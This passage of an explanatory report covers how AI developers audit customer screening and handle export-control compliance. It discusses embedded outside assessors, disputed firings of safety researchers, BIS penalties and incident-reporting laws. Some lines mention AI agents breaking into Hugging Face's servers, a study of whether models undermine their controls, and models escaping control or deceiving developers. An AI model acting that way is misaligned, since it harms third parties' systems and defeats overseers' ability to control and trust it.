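Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no wrong decision. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One wrong decision in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 alerts without an error.

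A 1% error rate may still be too high, because so few alerts are true (9 of the 1,009 in the earlier example). If reviewers wrongly dismissed three of the nine, only 0.3% of the dismissed alerts would be errors, but the reviewers would have missed a third of the malicious accounts. A random sample of 300 dismissed alerts would include none of the three about 34% of the time.

The auditor should therefore check every dismissed alert about weapons and a sample of the other dismissed alerts. Sampling accounts that the software never flagged is very unlikely to help. If one malicious account remained among roughly 999,000, a sample of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of including it. Planting test cases is a better way to find out whether the software misses malicious accounts.

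### The power to stop a sale

An audit achieves little if the sales department can ignore its findings, so someone outside sales has to be able to stop a transaction. At an AI company, that person's role depends on the type of service. An employee on duty can suspend a hosted account within minutes and restore it if the suspicion was wrong. Delivering model weights is irreversible, so it should require advance written approval from an officer who answers to neither sales nor the research team. For compute rental, the same officer should approve large contracts and any expansion that takes a customer near the licensing threshold.

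If the chief executive can overrule the compliance officer, the company should require written reasons and send a copy to the board. It should also withhold sales commission until the checks are complete, so that staff gain nothing by rushing them.

Training should cover what each group is likely to see. Salespeople need to notice when a reseller won't identify its customers. Support engineers should know where to report a suspicious file name, and network engineers should know that linking two data centres can create a licence requirement. A planted enquiry tests the training better than a quiz. An auditor could pose as a buyer who asks the salesperson not to write down the end use, then check whether the salesperson tells the compliance officer.

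### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside their companies in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The six METR staff have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, although those examiners work for a regulator that the bank didn't choose.

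Redactions have already limited what an outside assessor could publish. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

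METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits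 on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent a firm conclusion.

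These programmes appear to examine models and safety practices, not customer screening. Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture, for example, covers model evaluations, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An assessor who tests safeguards may well look at how the company handles alerts, but checking whether a customer in Singapore has a parent company in Beijing is different work that needs people who can read company registries.

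Customer screening may be easier to audit than a model's risks, because an auditor can check a claim such as "we screened this customer on 3 March". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. This is a fair objection to auditing whether a model might escape human control. For a screening audit, developers could give an export auditor a sample of accounts with the names removed, and reveal a name only where the auditor needs it to check a match or an owner.

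Deciding who should pay the auditor is a harder problem. Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Exporters usually pay their auditors too. When BIS settles a case, however, it can require an outside audit and a copy of the results, which otherwise only the company would see.

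### Who may speak to an assessor

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals ["were not about safety concerns or speaking out"], according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

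The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak.

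There is not enough public evidence to tell who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control what assessors see, including export law, since showing listed technology to a foreign assessor in San Francisco could be a deemed export. But if employees learn the limits only when someone loses a job, they will tell assessors as little as possible.

OpenAI and its competitors could avoid much of this by agreeing the rules before an assessment starts. Those rules should name the material that needs clearance, set a deadline of a day or two for clearing it, and let employees discuss everything else. Each company should also put its reasons in writing before it disciplines anyone over contact with an assessor, and have a board member who was not involved review them.

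California law offers limited help. It protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It does not list private assessors such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

### Disclosing a violation to BIS

If an audit uncovers an unlicensed export, the EAR generally let the company choose whether to tell BIS. But if the company deliberately hides a significant violation, BIS counts that against it. A company that discloses sends a short first notice to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, then investigates and normally submits a full account within 180 days. It can report minor or technical violations briefly and combine several in one submission.

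BIS's penalty guidelines set the starting point for a fine:

| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

The maximum penalty for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction value or a fixed sum, which was about $374,000 in 2025. BIS then adjusts the penalty for the facts of the case. An effective compliance programme can reduce it, particularly if the company found the violation through the programme and fixed the cause, but BIS gives little credit for a manual that nobody followed.

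In November 2024 BIS fined the US chip maker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for 74 shipments, worth $17.1 million, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries had disclosed the shipments and cooperated. It blamed a data-entry error made before the listing. The fine was about 3% of the shipments' value. If BIS treated the case as an ordinary one, the starting point for the fine was at most $8.55 million. An auditor might have found the weakness earlier by entering a listed name in every field of a test order.

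By contrast, the design-software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to a BIS penalty of more than $95 million over sales worth about $45 million to a Chinese military university. Cadence had not voluntarily disclosed the sales, and it pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Disclosure explains only part of the difference, because some of Cadence's staff in China had known who the customer was and used another name for it.

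The formula suits compute rental better than hosted access. Renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13.3 million a year, so the starting point for the fine in an ordinary, disclosed violation would be up to $6.6 million. For a $20 subscription it would be up to $10, whatever the customer did with the model, and the fine could not deter anyone unless BIS found the case egregious.

A developer that discovers it has sent weights to a barred customer should immediately stop providing that customer with weights, updates and support. The EAR restrict further dealings with an item once a company knows that someone exported it illegally, so the developer may need BIS's permission even to help with the copy it already sent.

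### Incident reports

AI developers also have to report some dangerous events, whether or not they broke an export rule. The deadlines are much shorter than the one for a BIS disclosure.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
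| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

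California's definition covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan's December figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that number, so an incident involving one of them might not trigger a report. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model is in its highest risk class is 10²⁵ operations, so its rules would cover more of these models.

Breaking an export rule is a violation even if it hurts nobody. A developer that sends weights to an Entity List company without the required licence has a violation to disclose to BIS but probably nothing to report to California. California may require a report if a lawful customer in Ohio uses a hosted model to plan an attack that kills dozens of people, even though nobody exported anything.

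A theft of model weights could involve both AI incident reporting and export controls. The EU's code of practice asks for a report of a serious security breach within five days, while California requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer may also want to tell BIS, especially if its own staff gave the thief access without checking the person's identity.

The order of these reports can affect the penalty. BIS gives credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before a federal agency has learned of the matter from another source and opened an inquiry. A state office might pass an incident report to a federal agency within hours, so a developer that suspects an export violation should send BIS its first notice the same day.
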